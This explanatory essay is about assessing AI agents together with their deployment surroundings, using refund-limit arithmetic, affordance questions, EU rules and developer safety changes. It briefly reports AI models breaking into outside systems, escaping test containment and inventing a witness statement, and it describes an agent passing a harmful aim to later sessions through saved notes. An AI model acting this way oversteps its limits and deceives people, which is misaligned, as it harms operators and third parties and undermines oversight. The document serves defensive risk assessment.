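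By October 2026 Google was looking at more than the two skills. The loss-of-control chapter of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the tracked level and separately makes a "holistic assessment" of the risk, stating its scope and key assumptions. The report also covers monitoring and prevention, and examines the model for cheating and overreach. Such a holistic assessment can include the facts about access and oversight that the 2025 argument left unspecified as "deployment Y".

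## How to evaluate an agent together with its surroundings

A company that assesses a deployment can learn, for example, that the agent handling refunds for its shop cannot lose more than a certain sum in a week. This finding applies only to that agent in that deployment, and it stops applying when somebody changes the deployment. It is much narrower than a finding about the model itself, such as that it failed all ten hacking exercises in a test. But it covers harm that an agent does with access it already has, which skill tests leave out.

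CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder for reaching it. These resources include expertise, money, tools, access, authority and a distribution network, and most actors already have some of them. CSIS mainly considers people who use AI to supply the resources they lack. An agent instead gets access and authority from its operator, and the model's skill only has to make up for what is still missing.

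The operator, rather than the developer, therefore has to do much of the evaluation, because only the operator can say how large a payment the agent may make, whether the backups work and who reads the alerts.

### The model as one part of eleven

Google DeepMind had not published a description of the system that its safety case was about, so Barrett and colleagues drew up their own, with eleven components, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The last column below applies this description to the agent that clears out old user accounts.

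| Group | Component | In the account-clearing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human governance | Task originator | The manager who wants old accounts removed |
| | Reviewer | Whoever approves deletions, if anyone does |
| Orchestration | Agent software | The program that runs the model in a loop |
| | Prompt and context assembly | The instructions and the staff list |
| | Memory and stored state | Notes from earlier sessions |
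| Inference | Language model | The part that developers usually test |
| Safety controls | Policy and access control | The rules on which accounts it may touch |
| | Monitors | Software that flags unusual deletions |
| | Logging | The record of what it deleted |
| | Escalation and incident response | The person on call who can switch it off |
| Tool execution | Tool gateway | The connection that carries out its commands |

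Google DeepMind tested only the language model. Some of the other ten components add to what the agent can do, and others restrict it. For instance, the agent may learn from stored notes which server matters, while access control may keep it away from that server. Barrett and colleagues argue that a reviewer should ask whether the whole system could create, amplify or conceal harm.

The list is most useful for finding gaps between components. A log helps only if somebody reads it, and a monitor helps only if its alert reaches someone who can stop the agent. Target had alerts and Knight Capital had a screen that showed the losses growing, but neither company acted in time. The reviewers therefore distinguish between who sets the task, who checks the work and who can halt it. In a small business, one person may have all three roles and will sometimes be away.

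The reviewers also want to know where the agent gets its goals and its knowledge of its deployment, and where it does its planning. An assessor can answer much of this without understanding how the model works internally. The account-clearing agent, for example, gets its goal from the manager's request and its knowledge of the staff from a list in the prompt.

The eleven components are one team's reconstruction, and another team might divide the system differently. They also cover only the system itself. CrowdStrike's faulty file did so much damage because millions of computers received it, and none of the components records that number. The reviewers ask for a separate description of the environment, which may be more important than the component list for an agent with wide reach.

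### Questions about context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues offer a set of questions for judging a deployment. They focus on the agent's surroundings because researchers do not agree on which skills an AI would need to escape control, what those skills consist of, or how much of each would be enough. An operator can already answer questions about access while those disagreements remain.

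Their questions come in three groups:

- **Context.** What is the job, and where will the agent do it? Would a malfunction there have severe effects? How might a failure spread through connected systems, including ones that contain no AI?
- **Affordances.** Does the task need this affordance? What could the agent do with it, and what would be the worst result?
- **Permissions.** What is the least the agent needs? If it gets more, what will people stop seeing, and is the benefit worth that?

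For both affordances and permissions, they add the question of whether a more advanced system might talk somebody into granting extra ones.

Suppose the IT department asks these questions about its account-clearing agent. The agent needs a connection to the staff directory, but it doesn't need email, because the directory can notify account holders automatically. If the agent can disable accounts but not delete them, someone can restore a wrongly disabled account within minutes of the owner complaining. These two restrictions remove most of the possible harm, and the department can set them without learning anything new about the model.

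Evaluators cannot literally follow the advice to consider every action an affordance could enable when the affordance is a command line, which allows more actions than anyone could list. The advice is practical for a narrow tool, such as a button that only disables one dormant account. An operator who cannot list what a tool permits has a good reason to look for a narrower one.

The Apollo group designed the questions for loss of control, but they work as well for harms such as the loss of a customer database. The group recommends repeating the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. CSIS recommends reassessment after material changes in the model's performance. Under that rule alone, an operator could raise an agent's payment limit tenfold without a reassessment.

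### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 5,000 refund requests a day and is allowed to pay up to $200 on each. The shop audits the payments once a week. If the agent paid the maximum every time, it would pay out $1 million a day, or $7 million between audits. This is the most harm it could do through refunds before an audit, and it would need no more skill than it takes to approve a refund.

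The shop then limits the agent's total refunds to $20,000 a day. The worst case falls to 7 × $20,000 = $140,000, a fiftieth of what it was. The model, its test scores and any bad habits it has stay the same. More generally, the worst case is the most the agent can pay out in a day multiplied by the number of days before someone stops it, and the shop can look up both numbers.

The limit also makes the audit easier. It cuts the number of improper $200 refunds the agent could make in a week from 35,000 to 700, few enough for one person to check them all.

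The agent can also do harm in other ways. It may be able to read customers' addresses and write to them in the shop's name. It could refuse every valid claim, which would drive customers away rather than lose the shop money directly. Because there is a daily limit, it could also use it all up on bogus claims by nine in the morning and leave genuine customers waiting. A full assessment would need an estimate for each of these.

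For the refund route, the shop could make this safety claim: *through refunds, the agent can cost us no more than $140,000 before we stop it, even if the model is misaligned.* The claim depends on four conditions:

1. The payment system itself enforces the daily limit, and counts the refunds from every copy of the agent together.
2. The agent cannot change the limit or get around the payment system, and no employee can raise the limit alone at its request.
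3. The agent has no other way to give away money or anything like it, such as vouchers.
4. Auditors check the payments every seven days, can recognise improper ones, and can halt the agent the same day.

Several ordinary business decisions would void the claim. The shop might raise the limit for a holiday sale, let the agent issue vouchers, or start a second agent with a limit of its own. It might connect the agent's memory to that of another agent with wider permissions. Skipping one audit would double the possible loss to $280,000. The shop should therefore name someone who must approve such changes and recalculate the possible loss.

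Replacing the model matters mainly for the second condition. A highly capable model might find a flaw in the payment system, just as the models that attacked Hugging Face found flaws in software meant to contain them. The developer's skill tests help here because a low score is good evidence that the agent cannot bypass the limit.

### What clean tests prove

Suppose the shop also tests the agent before using it and sees no improper refunds in 300 independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the agent would still fail an average of 200 times in 20,000 sessions.

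Trials are often less independent than they look. If the 300 trials are 30 customer complaints run ten times each, and the agent nearly always treats the same complaint the same way, the shop has in effect run 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 9.5%, or up to 1,900 failures in 20,000 sessions.

The limit protects the shop even against failures that the tests missed. At a failure rate of 1%, the agent would mishandle about 350 of its 35,000 weekly cases, and at $200 each this would cost $70,000, half of what the limit allows. So if the tests are representative, they support a lower estimate of the loss than the limit does. But a new kind of complaint that appeared in none of the trials could make every copy of the agent fail at once, and the shop would then lose $7 million without the limit or $140,000 with it.

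The trials also have to include the surroundings. An agent that cannot reach a payment system during the test cannot make an improper payment, so a clean result would not show whether it would make one in real use. The shop could run the trials on a copy of the real system with dummy money and the same limits and stored notes. It could also plant some improper refunds to test whether the auditors find them.

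OpenAI did something similar in July 2026 with a model that had misbehaved during internal use. The company recreated a few of the settings where this had happened, added new monitoring and ran the model again. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. Testing the model and its safeguards together shows how well the safeguards catch misaligned actions, which a skill test cannot show. However, OpenAI chose settings where it already knew something had gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

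### Permissions that change between sessions

Testing an agent one session at a time can miss harm that develops across two. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, October 2026) studied this with 11 leading models and 20 invented workplace scenarios. In the first session, an agent had a harmful aim but lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to act on it. In a later session, an agent with no such aim and an unrelated task was able to take the harmful action and could read notes that the first agent had saved.

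The later agent carried out the harmful action in 58% of runs when the researchers had given the first agent an explicit aim, and in 18% when they had only described what that agent cared about. An automated check of the saved notes reduced the rate by only about half. Weak agents matter too, because Das and colleagues found that weaker models could pass an aim on to more capable ones.

Each session might have passed an inspection on its own, because the first agent lacked the permissions to do the harm and the second was not trying to cause it. The harm happened because the notes carried over to a session with different permissions. An assessor should therefore treat all sessions that share a memory as one deployment and count every permission that any of them has. If the shop's refund agent shares notes with an agent that pays suppliers, the $140,000 claim no longer covers all the harm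 the refund agent could cause.

The study is good evidence that harm can pass from one session to another, but weak evidence of how often this will happen in ordinary businesses, so its percentages are not forecasts. The researchers gave the first agent its bad aim on purpose, designed the second session to make the harmful action possible, and used tools that only recorded what the agent tried to do. When they left out the bad aim, the harmful actions stopped.

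### What the European Union asks for

European regulators' guidance already covers an agent's surroundings. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security sorts the sources of large-scale risk into capabilities, propensities, and "affordances and other systemic risk sources". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise notes that developers must look beyond a model's capabilities.

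The third group has 13 entries, including access to tools and critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, the number of users, the vulnerability of whatever the model might affect, and interactions with other AI systems. The group is broader than the usual meaning of "affordance", but it covers most of the factors that made the accidents at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike so large.

The Code gives developers duties based on the list. They must evaluate affordances as well as skill, and their tests must at least match the model's expected use, including its access to tools. A change in affordances can prompt a new round of lighter tests. Before release, developers must report their assumptions about how others will build the model into products. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for safety would no longer hold, as the shop did when it listed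 the changes that would void its claim.

However, capability is still the main criterion for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The European Commission asks developers to sort models into risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", though they may add other measures. A developer could therefore study a model's affordances carefully but base the decision on its test scores.

The Code also does not cover weak models. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* had expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text. A weak model with control of a payment system would fall outside the chapter, however much money it could move.

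A developer can skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The PDF of the text dated 10 July 2025 requires the developer to check for relevant differences in affordances between the two models, but the Future of Life Institute's web edition leaves affordances out of that sentence. Both versions also require that the developer have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased, so the practical difference may be small. But a reader of the web edition could easily conclude that an old model with new tools doesn't need to be reassessed.

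### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

After their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI changed the environments in which they train and test models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. When somebody configured it wrongly, nothing else kept the model off the internet.

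Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it added more safeguards. A new automated monitor checks for attempts to break out of a test and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to run such tests without internet access by default, and to verify before every evaluation that access is blocked. Testers should confirm that the task is possible, because agents given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to finish. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may be false.

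In October Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its account of unintended actions by Claude. This would have prevented the false murder tip, which came from an automated test on live web pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been just as likely to invent a witness statement, but it could not have sent it to anyone.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's account of its own changes, followed in November. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has introduced safety cases, and it reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release. Repeating the review makes sense even if the model hasn't changed, because after each move more people can use it and it can reach more systems.

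These measures mainly cover powerful models inside the companies and at their testing partners. Anthropic states that its rules for testers do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. The rules would hardly work for the online shop, whose refund agent would be useless without a connection to the payment system. The shop has to limit that connection instead of removing it, and Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do this for it.

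### Incomplete lists and changing deployments

One objection is that nobody can list everything an agent's surroundings offer it. *Capability Risks*, from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is a good attempt. It covers 45 risks, including deleting database tables and agents raising their own privileges. For business transactions, it lists "allowing unauthorised transactions" and the theft of payment credentials. But the $7 million loss from the refund agent would consist of payments the shop had authorised the agent to make, so someone who read the list strictly might miss that loss.

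Experienced companies miss things as well. Colonial Pipeline had forgotten about the login that its intruders used to get in. Anthropic had spent months before July tightening its security, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those that outside companies ran.

The objection is correct, but it weakens some safety claims more than others. Showing that an agent can do no harm requires a complete list of everything the agent could do. Showing that the refund claim holds requires only a complete list of the ways money can leave through the agent, and the shop can keep that list short by routing every payment through one system with one limit. The limit then applies even to bad refunds that nobody anticipated. It won't prevent harms that don't involve payments, so the shop still needs to think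 about those, and will probably miss some.

A second difficulty is that developers do not control what customers do. A developer might assess a model for answering emails, and a customer might then connect it to the payroll system. To address this, the developer could publish the conditions under which its safety argument holds, and the customer could check them before connecting the model to anything. The developer could also ship its agent software with low default limits, so that customers have to raise them deliberately. Many customers will raise them without redoing any assessment, but they will have been warned, and the developer will be able to show what it had claimed.

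Models that anyone can download make this harder, because they have no fixed surroundings and their developer cannot enforce any conditions. The developer can only argue that the model is unable to cause harm, and that argument rarely works for harms as simple as emptying an account. The European Commission lists delaying the downloadable version as one possible safeguard. The delay gives the developer time to see how people use the model before making a release that cannot be undone.

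An operator who runs a downloaded model can make this argument even when the model's developer cannot, because the operator's deployment has fixed surroundings. If the shop replaced its agent's model with a free downloaded one and kept the four conditions, the most it could lose through refunds would still be $140,000.

### The cost of tight limits

Restrictions also make agents less useful. Suppose that on a normal day one in ten of the shop's 5,000 requests deserves a refund, and the average refund is $30. The agent then pays out $15,000, which is within its limit of $20,000 a day. If a faulty batch of kettles doubles the number of valid claims, the shop owes customers $30,000, and a third of that has to wait for a person or for the next day. The manager will be tempted to raise the limit that afternoon, perhaps permanently.

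Developers face the same cost on a larger scale, such as the extra computing power that OpenAI's monitoring uses. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company doesn't plan to charge customers for this directly, but pauses in training will probably mean longer waits for new agents.

The shop could also keep its worst case at $140,000 by auditing every day instead of every week and raising the daily limit to $140,000, which would cover even the week of the faulty kettles several times over. It would pay for more of an auditor's time to keep fewer customers waiting. Which option is cheaper depends on wages and on how many customers leave when a refund is late, and the shop can find that out more easily than any AI developer can.
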